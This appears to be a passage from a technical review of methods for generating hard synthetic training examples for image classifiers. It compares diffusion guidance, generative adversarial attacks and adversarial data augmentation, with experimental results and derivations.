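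The earlier datasets came with different training procedures, so Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' controlled experiments are better evidence about guidance. On ImageNet-100, with the same number of training steps, training on four million ordinary generated images gave 62.3% accuracy. Deliberate Practice reached 62.7% with 128,000 images and 68.9% with 3.1 million. Its largest set also beat the four million ordinary images on sketches (45.8% against 36.4%) and renditions (71.3% against 60.9%). With 1,000 classes, 640,000 images from Deliberate Practice gave 47.9% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for 13 million ordinary ones.

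Most of this gain comes from the guidance. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues kept adding new images in rounds but set the guidance strength ω to 0, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 68.0% to 61.6%. Adding unguided images in rounds gave about the same accuracy as generating them all at the start. The best value of ω was 0.05, and changing it to 0.03 or 0.07 lowered accuracy by a little over one point.

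Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained the classifiers only on synthetic data, but they used real validation images, 5,000 for ImageNet-100 and 50,000 for full ImageNet, to decide when to generate more. They also used the ImageNet-100 set to tune ω. To check that this hadn't inflated the results, they tested the final classifiers on ImageNet's real training photographs, which they had not used. Accuracy was 75.0% for ImageNet-100 and 55.7% for full ImageNet, slightly higher than on the validation images.

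They didn't test any of these classifiers under attack, so the results don't measure robust accuracy. Nobody altered the ImageNet-A photographs to fool the classifier under test, although they are sometimes called "natural adversarial examples". The results also don't show whether high-entropy images help or hurt under attack, compared with images guided toward well-separated classes.

### Hardness changes during training

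Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tracked the generated images that the classifier got wrong when they were added to the training set. As expected, its error on these images fell after it trained on them. But earlier versions of the classifier had also made fewer errors on them, so some examples had apparently become harder as the decision boundary moved.

Some of this pattern comes from the measurement itself. If images are chosen because one version of the classifier gets them wrong, almost any other version will probably do better on them. The generated pictures are more direct evidence that the classifier's weaknesses change. For the prompt "school bus", guidance early in training produced buses in odd colours or shades of grey, while later guidance produced unusual shapes and viewpoints, presumably because the classifier had learned to recognise buses in those colours.

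The choice of diffusion model also mattered, and newer versions did worse. In a test with 130,000 ordinary images, version 1.5 of the latent diffusion model gave 59.2% accuracy, version 2.1 gave 55.9% and the larger XL version gave 52.8%. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that the later models produce less varied images. Guidance can only steer toward images the diffusion model can make, so a model that produces attractive but similar images may be a poor source of hard examples.

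### An earlier version for rare classes

Deliberate Practice grew out of a method for datasets in which some classes or situations are rare. In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) first trained a classifier on the real, unbalanced data. They used this classifier to guide a diffusion model, generated enough images to even out the classes, and trained a new classifier on both the real and generated images. They used only one round of feedback.

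They compared three guidance signals: entropy, the classifier's loss, and a "hardness score". Using the loss reverses the classifier guidance of Dhariwal and Nichol. The sampler moves away from images that the classifier assigns to class y, while the diffusion model's own conditioning pulls it back toward that class. The hardness score measures how far an image lies from the average of its class in the classifier's internal features, adjusted for the spread of the class.

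The main test used ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 images per class. The table compares the signals on the ImageNet-LT validation images, and all rows include the rest of the method. Rare classes are those with fewer than 20 real images. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is closer.

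| Guidance signal | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, rare classes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 54.8% | 13.6 |
| Loss | 62.2% | 54.8% | 18.5 |
| Hardness score | 57.7% | 56.6% | 10.8 |
| Entropy | 65.7% | 57.7% | 21.4 |

Entropy gave the highest accuracy, although its images were the furthest from real ones by FID. The hardness score produced the images closest to real ones but the lowest overall accuracy, so tuning the generator for the best FID would have been the wrong choice here. The loss may have done worse than entropy because it rewards wrong labels, though the experiment doesn't test this.

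On the test set, entropy guidance reached 64.7% accuracy with 1.3 million generated images. Fill-Up, the previous best method that used generated images with the same type of classifier, reached 63.7% with 2.6 million. On Places-LT, an unbalanced set of scene photographs, the overall lead over Fill-Up was only 0.2 points. Accuracy on rare classes rose from 35.1% to 40.0%, but accuracy on common classes fell from 45.7% to 41.7%.

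A third dataset, NICO++, shows animals and objects in different settings, such as grass or water, and some combinations of subject and setting have no training images. Accuracy on the worst combination, the important measure here, was 32.7% with unguided images and 49.2% with entropy guidance, while average accuracy fell slightly, from 86.0% to 85.3%. Guidance may not explain the whole improvement, because the guided images also used real photographs as a starting point, while the unguided ones seem to have used text alone. The results again depended on guidance strength. The best setting was 0.03, and raising it to 0.05 reduced accuracy on the worst combination to 42.1%.

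Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used those real photographs because class names alone often produced the wrong thing. In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a horse, but the diffusion model generated the plant. For "carpenter's plane" it generated wooden aircraft, and most of its toucans were drawings. Giving the model a random real image of the class along with the name helped, but made the outputs too similar. Randomly deleting parts of the image's numerical description restored some variety. Deliberate Practice assumes that no real training images exist and prompts with class names, so it can't use this correction, and some of its images may well have wrong labels as a result.

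In 2023, generating an image took 21.9 seconds with entropy guidance and 3.8 seconds without it, even though the program computed the guidance only at every fifth step.

### Rewarding influence rather than uncertainty

High-entropy images aren't always useful, and the decline under strong guidance shows that some are harmful. The influence reward that Kim and colleagues applied to medical images in July 2026 is meant to measure usefulness more directly.

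Kim and colleagues rewarded the gap between an image's effect on the held-out loss for its own class and its effect on the loss for the other class. An image that helps the classifier recognise its own class tends to hurt it on the other, so the two effects cancel when averaged, and the average had no consistent relationship with the results of training. Across 100 small training sets, a larger gap went with a lower validation loss, but the correlation was only −0.24. The gap explains about 6% of the variation in loss between the sets, so it predicts the loss of any one set poorly.

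They also tried a cruder way of getting hard examples, fine-tuning the diffusion model on the held-out breast images that the classifier had misclassified. This gave an AUC of 0.778, lower than the 0.828 with real images alone and the 0.885 with the influence reward. The result suggests that imitating misclassified images is not enough, but there were only 15 of them, and fine-tuning on so few images could do damage whether or not they were hard.

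Deliberate Practice needs extra computation to guide every image, but it always uses the current classifier. Kim and colleagues instead spent about five GPU hours on fine-tuning, after which generating each image took no more compute than usual. However, their reward comes from a single saved version of the classifier, so it can't adapt if different examples become hard later. Their method also needs a reasonably good classifier to start from. With 16 training images per class, the breast-image classifier was only about 66% accurate and gave unreliable rewards, so they doubled the number of images. The held-out set could be smaller than in the main experiments, at least for chest images. Cutting it from 135 images per class to 16 lowered the average AUC only from 0.944 to 0.943.

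## How generated hard examples differ from adversarial examples

Hard-example generators and adversarial attacks both search for inputs on which the target classifier has a high loss. An attack changes individual inputs, while an ideal generator makes the difficult kinds of realistic input more common.

### One objective, two limits

Both methods search for the data distribution on which the classifier does worst, but under different limits. For the attacker, the limit is distance. Suppose a rule T moves each real input x to a point T(x) no more than ε away. The attacker wants the rule that gives the highest average loss:

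$$\max_{T:\ \|T(x)-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[L(\theta, T(x), y)\right]$$

*Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the highest average loss an attacker can cause with a rule for moving inputs equals the average of the worst losses around the individual inputs, which is the quantity adversarial training minimizes. The two are equal because the attacker can move each input without affecting the others, so the best rule raises the loss on each input as much as possible.

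For the generator, the limit is a penalty for straying from the real data. Let p(x | y) be the distribution of real examples of class y, and q(x | y) the distribution of generated ones. The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(x\mid y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The penalty here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the generated examples. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite if the generator produces something that never occurs in the real data. A larger λ gives more weight to difficulty.

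To find the best q, multiply the objective by λ and combine the two averages:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[L] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{p\,e^{\lambda L}}\right]$$

The product p e^{λL} doesn't add up to 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

$$q^*(x\mid y) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,e^{\lambda L(\theta,x,y)}}{Z}$$

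The objective then equals log Z − KL(q ‖ q*). Only the KL term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals q*. The best generator therefore draws each example in proportion to its real frequency times e^{λL}. When λ is 0, it reproduces the real data distribution. When λ is 2, each additional unit of loss multiplies how often an example is drawn, relative to its real frequency, by e², or about 7.4. The entropy filter that Deliberate Practice approximates has the same form, with entropy in place of the loss.

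Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive this kind of formula for examples and labels together. In their version, classes that are difficult for the classifier also become more common, whereas the version above keeps the balance between classes fixed. They warn that a classifier trained directly on the generator's output gets worse if the generator starts to produce unrealistic examples or wrong labels. They therefore use the generator only to weight the real examples. This keeps the labels as reliable as those in the original dataset, but the classifier is never trained on new examples.

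A GAN only approximates the formula. The KL penalty can grow without limit, whereas the discriminator's penalty in the three-player GAN cannot.

| | Adversarial example | Generated hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Within ε of one real input | Anything the generator can produce |
| Source of the label | Copied from the real input | The class requested from the generator |
| Realism | Looks like the original if ε is small, but may contain patterns that real data lacks | Depends on the generator and on the penalty for straying from real data |
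| Cost per example | Several gradient steps, repeated as the classifier changes | One pass through a trained GAN, or a full sampling run of a diffusion model, plus the cost of training the generator |
| Coverage | Only the surroundings of existing examples | New scenes and combinations, if the generator has learned to make them |

### Adversarial examples usually leave the data distribution

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested how far ordinary adversarial examples are from real data. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter randomly shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated. Because they knew exactly how each image was made, they could search for the nearest image to an adversarial example that the same process could produce. They almost always got back the original letter, because the attack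 had added a pattern that the process could not produce.

A generator with a KL penalty could never produce an image outside the data distribution, because the penalty would be infinite. A search for adversarial examples can also stay within the distribution. Stutz and colleagues did this by changing properties such as rotation and slant or, when the process that generated the dataset was unknown, by changing the input of a trained generator. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

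When Stutz and colleagues added ordinary examples to a classifier's training data, its test error fell, and so did the success rate of attacks that stayed within the data distribution. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed.

Training on realistic hard examples improved clean accuracy, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on clothing and face images, which the generators imitated poorly. On the letters, ordinary adversarial training needed up to about twice as much data as normal training to reach the same clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has to learn the noise patterns in addition to the task. Realistic hard examples are a natural way to improve clean accuracy, but these experiments give little reason to expect them to stop a bounded attack.

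### A worked example

An invented classification problem with a single input number shows the difference. Positive and negative examples are equally common and follow normal distributions with means of +1 and −1, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier has its threshold at 0 and an error rate of 15.9%. If the current classifier's threshold is at 0.3, it misclassifies 24.2% of positives and 9.7% of negatives, for a total error rate of 16.9%.

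An attacker who can lower each positive by 0.2 pushes those between 0.3 and 0.5 below the threshold of 0.3, raising the share of positives the classifier misses to 30.9%. The newly missed points land between 0.1 and 0.3, where "positive" is still the more likely label.

Now take the ideal generator, with λ at 2 and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Missed positives become e² times as common relative to the others, and their share of the generated positives is

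$$\frac{0.242\,e^2}{0.242\,e^2 + 0.758} \approx 0.70$$

The classifier misses 70% of the generated positives, even though real positives also take each of those values. As λ increases, the share it misses approaches 100%.

Below 0.3, generated positives are about 2.9 times as common as real ones. If the classifier trains on them together with ordinary negatives, the best single threshold for the training set is about −0.53. This overshoots the correct value of 0, replacing the original bias with a larger one in the opposite direction. The classifier then misses only 6.3% of real positives but wrongly accepts 32.0% of negatives, and its total error rises from 16.9% to 19.1%.

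Making the negatives hard in the same way doesn't fix this. Negatives become rarer below 0.3 while positives become more common there, so the best threshold drops to −0.77 and the total error rises to 22.4%. Simply repeating the process doesn't fix it either. If the generator makes new hard positives for the classifier whose threshold is −0.53 and the old ones are discarded, the next threshold moves back up to about 0.17.

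Mixing in real data helps. If a fifth of the positives are generated, the threshold is −0.16 and the error is 16.2%, lower than at the start. If half are generated, the error is 17.2%, slightly higher than at the start. In this toy problem, real data alone would give the best threshold, because it is unlimited and a single threshold is easy to learn. Hard examples can only help when data or training time is short, or when the real training set is missing something.

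In this example, even the best classifier would get about two thirds of the missed positives wrong, because they lie below 0, where it would call them negative. The other third lie between 0 and 0.3. Only these meet the requirement, in Stutz and colleagues' definition of realistic adversarial examples, that the true label remain the most likely one.

### Why the discriminator has to see the label

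In the same example, an input of −1.5 is perfectly ordinary. Across the two classes together, it is about three quarters as common as the most common value. But the label "positive" is correct there only 4.7% of the time:

$$p(+\mid x=-1.5) = \frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx 0.047$$

A discriminator that sees only the input cannot detect that a realistic example has the wrong label. If the generator's penalty measured only the distance from the two classes combined, with λ still at 2, the generator would place 91% of its "positives" below 0.3. About 79% of real examples in that region are negatives, so most of the classifier's apparent mistakes would be correct answers.

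A discriminator that judges the input and label together compares the example with real positives. Real positives are only about 4% as common at −1.5 as at +1, so the penalty at −1.5 is much larger. Zhang and colleagues build on *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, whose discriminator also checks real images paired with labels predicted by the classifier. Only the label can be wrong in these pairs, because the images are real.

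Even a discriminator of this kind may not be enough if the generator's reward is the cross-entropy loss. That loss is −log f(y | x), where f is the classifier's probability for the label, so the optimum becomes

$$q^*(x\mid y) \propto \frac{p(x\mid y)}{f(y\mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

This is Ho and Salimans's formula for classifier guidance with a negative weight. Suppose the classifier is perfect, so that f(y | x) is the true probability p(y | x), and set λ = 1. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y) / p(y | x) = p(x) / p(y), so the optimum is p(x). The generator then samples from the whole data distribution, whatever label is requested. In the worked example, half of the examples generated as positives would come from the negative class.

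The result requires every input to have at least a small chance of belonging to each class. Clear photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap, so the effect should be weaker for them. But the effect is another reason to keep λ small, as the three-player GAN does, or to set a target for difficulty, as Suri and colleagues do.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

An attacker can use a generator too. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the requirement that an adversarial example lie close to a real one. Let 𝒪 be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label that people would give an image and f(x) the classifier's answer. The set of unrestricted adversarial examples is

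$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

Bounded adversarial examples are the special case in which x also lies within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same human label. The general definition includes every ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. It also includes a generated hard example if the classifier gets it wrong and people agree with its label. Examples that the classifier gets right with low confidence are hard but not adversarial.

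An attacker may need only one image that works, however rare such images are, while a training set needs many different hard images, mixed with ordinary data in sensible proportions.

Song and colleagues first train an auxiliary classifier GAN, which includes a classifier c that predicts an image's label. They then freeze the GAN and search over the generator's noise input z, much as Xia and colleagues later searched over the age of a brain scan. The search starts from a random z⁰ and a requested class, and it lowers the sum of three terms. The first is lower when the target classifier assigns the image to a chosen wrong class, and the second is lower when c still assigns it to the requested class. The third keeps z near z⁰, because without it every search might end at the same image.

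The label check works only if c and the target classifier make different mistakes. Song and colleagues assume this without proving it, so they showed each image to five crowd workers and used the majority vote as the true label.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten-digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. For one of these classifiers, the guarantee rules out any successful attack with ε = 0.1 on 94.2% of test digits. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that this classifier got wrong, and the workers agreed with the requested label for 88.8% of them, but for only 57.3% when the requested digit was a 1. The researchers note that the guarantee still holds, because it covers only small changes to existing images.

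Generated images had a success rate of 85.2% against an adversarially trained digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, compared with 10.4% for the best published bounded attack at the time. Workers shown a generated image next to a real one picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When bounded attacks were made strong enough to reach a similar success rate, workers picked out the altered images 88% to 93% of the time.

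Most of these images were hard only for the classifier they were made for. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the images that had fooled the adversarially trained network and that workers had approved. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training got 95.1% of them right, and one with a different architecture got 92.7%. If a generator finds mistakes peculiar to one network, training another network on its images may help very little.

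### A generator that adapts to the classifier

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator's parameters instead of searching over its input. Their set-up resembles the three-player GAN, except that the target classifier stays fixed. The generator receives the usual GAN loss plus the difference

$$f(\hat{x})_y - \max_{c\neq y} f(\hat{x})_c$$

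where f(x̂)_c is the classifier's score for class c on the generated image x̂. Lowering this difference makes a wrong class win.

Simply adding the two losses ruined the training. To find out why, Dunn and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the losses' gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and very close to 0 for two random directions in so many dimensions. When they trained from scratch, it tended towards −1, which meant that almost any step that made the images more deceptive also made them less realistic.

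They started from a GAN that already produced realistic images, which reduced the conflict. They also replaced the sum with a loss that gives little further reward once the classifier is fooled. Finally, they used this combined loss at only a random fraction of training steps and the ordinary GAN loss at the rest. Without this last change, nearly all the images fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic.

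After this fine-tuning, the generator produces an image in a single pass, while Song and colleagues' search takes 100 to 500 steps. Dunn and colleagues report a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times, not counting the time to fine-tune.

Human judges confirmed the requested label for 80% of the fine-tuned generator's images that fooled a certified digit classifier. The other 20% had wrong or unclear labels, which is a large share for training data. Judges confirmed the label for only 66% of the original GAN's images that the same classifier got wrong, so generating ordinary images and keeping those that a good classifier gets wrong may produce a set in which a third have bad labels. For a classifier without special protection, judges confirmed the label for 90% of the fine-tuned generator's images, perhaps because the generator didn't have to distort them as much to fool the classifier.

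On ImageNet, after fewer than 40 steps of fine-tuning, more than 99% of the images from BigGAN, a large GAN, fooled the classifier. Making the classifier give a particular wrong answer was harder. About 100 steps were typically enough to get that answer for more than 10% of images, and the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality where higher is better, typically fell from 70 to about 12.

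### Can training on these examples stop the attack?

Dunn and colleagues tried to defend a digit classifier by training it on the generator's output. In each round, they reset the GAN to its original state and fine-tuned it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps. They then generated 80,000 new images, added them to the earlier ones and trained the classifier until it got almost every image right. In the first few rounds, the newly tuned generator still reached a success rate of over 80%. After 30 rounds, with 2.4 million generated images in the training set, the generator could still produce new kinds of image that fooled the classifier.

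The same kind of training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, which uses a fixed generator. Once the classifier had learned to handle the images this generator could produce, the search found few new mistakes. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a generator whose parameters can change is unlikely to run out of new mistakes to expose.

The added images may still have helped. Clean accuracy depends on how often ordinary inputs land in the classifier's weak spots, while an attacker only needs to find a few that remain. The success rates in this experiment are also based on the requested labels, which no human checked against the images, so they include some images that the classifier was right to reject. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, as in the earlier test, the classifier was also trained on those errors.

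Zhang and colleagues report better results from a method that updates all its networks together. An extra attacker network changes the generator's noise input to raise the target classifier's loss, while the discriminator keeps the images and labels plausible. The classifier trains on these images, real images and ordinary bounded adversarial examples. The table compares this method's accuracy, in percent, with that of ordinary training and RST, a form of adversarial training that, like this method, uses unlabelled images. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong bounded attacks, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

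| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Song and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Ordinary | 80.2 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| RST | 71.8 | 41.8 | 89.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83.0 | 43.7 | 92.6 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| RST | 50.3 | 13.4 | 41.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 52.0 | 17.2 | 38.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the method beat ordinary training even on clean images, but it could also learn from 46,000 unlabelled images, while ordinary training used only the 4,000 labelled ones. On CIFAR-100 it lost seven points of clean accuracy, so the title's claim of robustness "without compromise" doesn't hold on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues also write that their method has the highest accuracy under every bounded attack, but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.4%, compared with 43.7% for RST.

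The results against unrestricted attacks are weaker evidence than they appear. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 92.6% of the attack images right but only 83.0% of ordinary test photographs, so the attack didn't test it very hard. This was also the fixed-generator attack, which Dunn and colleagues had already found easy to defend against. Removing the generated adversarial images lowered both clean and average robust accuracy, which suggests that they helped, but giving them too much weight also lowered both.

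### Diffusion versions

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, carried the idea over to diffusion models. They aim to sample from p(x | y, f(x) ≠ y), the real images of class y that the classifier gets wrong. This is the same distribution that the ideal generator approaches in the worked example as λ increases. While the model's own guidance pulls an image towards class y, each sampling step also moves it slightly towards a chosen wrong answer y_a:

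$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here s sets the strength of the push and σ_t is the amount of noise at that step. After a complete run, the program also adjusts the starting noise based on the classifier's output for the finished image, then runs again.

Dai and colleagues argue that searching over a GAN's input often changes the true class of the generated image. For example, a search for a mushroom that the classifier mislabels may produce an image of some other object. The classifier then labels that object correctly, but the attack still counts as a success because its label isn't "mushroom". Dai and colleagues expect many small changes during sampling to cause fewer such failures than one large change to a GAN's input.

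Against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, AdvDiff succeeded 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack. Its success rate was 41.6% against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each input and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. A version of AdvDiff in which any wrong answer counts as a success reached 75.2%, but its images were further from real ones, with an FID of 22.8 compared with 16.2. AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds per image and AutoAttack took half a second, so AdvDiff is slow for training that needs new examples at every step.

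Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model on adversarial examples instead of using guidance. They ran a bounded attack on the 60,000 MNIST training digits and kept the 51,918 altered images that their classifier misclassified, with the original labels. When they generated new digits with the trained model, the classifier's prediction differed from the requested label for 93.6% of them, compared with 0.5% for a diffusion model trained on unaltered digits.

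These images are new, so they don't have to stay close to any real digit. But the model learned from attacked images and seems to have learned the attack's noise patterns along with the digits. An example can therefore be unrestricted and still lie outside the distribution of real data. Beerens and colleagues suggest using such images for adversarial training but didn't test this. They did find that when they replaced only part of the training set with attacked images, the share of misleading outputs rose roughly in proportion to the share replaced. Someone who tampers with a diffusion model's training data could therefore spoil the images it makes for others.

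Realism and deception still conflict in newer generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this conflict makes training unstable, and that models may produce lower-quality images to fool the classifier more often. *NatADiff* (2025) describes a way to get more meaningful mistakes by using augmented images when computing the classifier's gradient, which weakens the noise-like part of the signal. The resulting images had slightly more visible flaws but were closer to the photographs in ImageNet-A.

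There is less evidence on defences. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that attackers of image classifiers can now compute gradients through all of DiffPure, but that nobody has published a comparable attack on the four diffusion-based defences for text and multimodal models. Those four may be less robust than reported against an attacker who knows how they work. For image classifiers, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses AutoAttack as its main test. AutoAttack makes only small changes to existing images, so a good score on it is weak evidence of robustness to images that an attacker generates from scratch.

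## Adversarial data augmentation: worst-case changes to real examples

Adversarial data augmentation starts from a real example, as an adversarial attack does, but allows much larger changes, such as a new background, a rotation or a covered limb. It usually aims to improve accuracy on ordinary or unfamiliar inputs rather than on inputs made by an attacker. These larger changes can make the original label wrong, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

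### Measuring distance in the classifier's features

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted a classifier trained on one source of data to work on sources it had never seen. Pixel distance is a poor limit for this. Recolouring a white digit on black as a red digit on green changes nearly every pixel but leaves the digit the same. They measured distance in the classifier's last hidden layer instead. Its outputs, written g(x), are the features that the final layer turns into class probabilities. For a real image x₀ with label y, the search tries to find

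$$\max_x \; L(\theta, x, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x) - g(x_0)\|_2^2$$

The method penalizes distance from the original image instead of setting a hard limit like ε. The altered image can move farther as long as the gain in loss outweighs the added penalty, which increases with γ.

The same formula describes a worst-case distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which the examples of one must move to match the other. Here, a move counts as half the squared distance between the example's old and new features, or as infinite if its label changes. Suppose we choose a distribution to maximize its average loss minus γ times its Wasserstein distance from the training data. Volpi and colleagues adapt a known theorem to show that this maximum equals the average of the single-image maxima above, so a program can search one image at a time.

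This penalty, unlike the KL penalty on an ideal generator, allows examples that never occur in the real data. It depends only on how far examples move, so the worst-case distribution can include coloured digits even if every training digit is black and white.

When γ is large, the solution is easy to approximate. Let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Shifting the features by d raises the loss by about s·d and incurs a distance penalty of γ‖d‖²/2, so the best shift is s/γ, and the net gain is ‖s‖²/(2γ). (The paper's main text omits the 2, but its proof includes it.) With cross-entropy, s is zero when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct class. Training on the altered images is therefore roughly like ordinary training with an added penalty on examples that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence.

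The algorithm alternates between training the classifier and searching for worst-case changes to images. In the digit experiments, it trained the classifier for 100 steps, altered a sample of images with 15 steps of gradient ascent each, and added the altered images to the dataset with their original labels. It repeated this for up to four rounds and then trained on the full dataset. Unlike adversarial training, this method keeps all the altered images, and later rounds can alter them further.

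### Results on digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other sets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from US mail). The table gives accuracy in percent with γ = 1.

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
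| One round of augmentation | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| Four rounds of augmentation | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |

Accuracy rose by three to five points on the three sets that look least like MNIST and fell by two points on USPS, the set most like MNIST. This drop is about as large as the variation between runs, but USPS accuracy was below the baseline in all 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds. Volpi and colleagues suggest that searching for the worst case moves away from the training data and so never covers sets that are very close to it.

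The value of γ hardly mattered across a range from a millionth to ten thousand. In theory, γ controls how far the images move. But the search took only 15 steps per image, so it probably often stopped well short of the maximum that the theory describes. The number of steps, rather than γ, may have limited how far the images moved.

In the second experiment, the network had to label every pixel of simulated street scenes as road, car, building and so on. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the types of object. Volpi and colleagues trained the network on highway scenes in one of five kinds of weather or light, then tested it on two towns in five conditions each. One round of augmentation improved all 50 scores. When the network was trained on night scenes, its average score rose from 13.1 to 21.8.

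Training on city scenes gave mixed results. With spring scenes, nine of the ten scores fell, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9. The method can therefore make results worse, and someone without data from the new source can't tell in advance whether it will.

### Learning which transformations are hard

Another way to protect the label is to search only among transformations known to preserve it. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training*, did this for human pose estimation, in which a network locates joints such as elbows and knees. If the program rotates a photograph, it can rotate the marked joints by the same angle, so the label stays exact.

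A second network, the augmentation network, takes the pose network's internal features for an image as input and selects how to alter that image. In an early version, it set the rotation directly, and training collapsed because it tended to turn people upside down, which is nearly always the hardest option. Peng and colleagues instead had it output probabilities over seven ranges of scale and nine of rotation, then randomly sampled a transformation from them. For occlusion, the network selected which cells of a 4 × 4 grid of features to blank out.

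Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through these random choices, so the program compares two altered copies of each image, one altered by sampling from the augmentation network's probabilities and one altered at random. The range sampled for the first copy becomes more probable if that copy has the higher loss, and less probable otherwise. A third of each batch gets only random alterations, to maintain performance on ordinary images.

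The share of joints located correctly rose from 90.9% to 91.5% on the test images of MPII, a standard set of photographs of people. It rose from 93.0% to 94.5% on a set of sports photographs, which removed about a fifth of the errors there. The baseline already used random scaling and rotation, so the gains come from choosing the alterations better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, applied the idea to image classification. It builds on AutoAugment, which searches for a good augmentation policy, a list of operations such as shearing, rotating or inverting colours, each with a strength. AutoAugment trains thousands of small classifiers to compare policies. Adversarial AutoAugment trains one classifier and has a policy network learn alongside it. For each batch, the program makes eight copies under eight different policies and trains the classifier on all of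 them. After each pass through the data, it makes the policies that caused above-average loss more probable:

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \beta\,\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=1}^{8} \tilde{L}_m\, \nabla \log p_m$$

Here θ_A denotes the policy network's parameters, β is the step size, p_m is the probability the network assigned to policy m, and L̃_m is that policy's average loss, normalised across the eight policies. The table shows test error rates in percent for Wide-ResNet on the two CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

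| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cropping and flipping | 3.87 | 18.80 | 23.69 |
| AutoAugment | 2.68 | 17.09 | 22.37 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | 1.90 | 15.49 | 20.60 |

Their best CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 1.36%, compared with 1.48% for the same network with AutoAugment. Training ResNet-50 took 1,280 GPU hours, which is a twelfth of what AutoAugment takes including its search, but eight times what it takes to train once with an existing policy.

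The adversarial part accounts for about a third of the total improvement on ImageNet. Training on eight copies of each image with standard augmentation and a different learning-rate schedule lowered the error from 23.69% to 22.70%. Choosing the augmentation policies at random lowered it to 21.68%, and learning them adversarially lowered it to 20.60%.

Even that third may not come from finding the hardest policies. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) replaced the policy network with an exhaustive search. After each pass through the CIFAR data, they measured the loss under every policy and used the one with the highest loss for the next pass. This lowered accuracy by about one point compared with a simple baseline, while random augmentation raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The exhaustive search used the two highest strengths 77% of the time.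 Adversarial AutoAugment used them less than 30% of the time and spread its choices fairly evenly over the operations.

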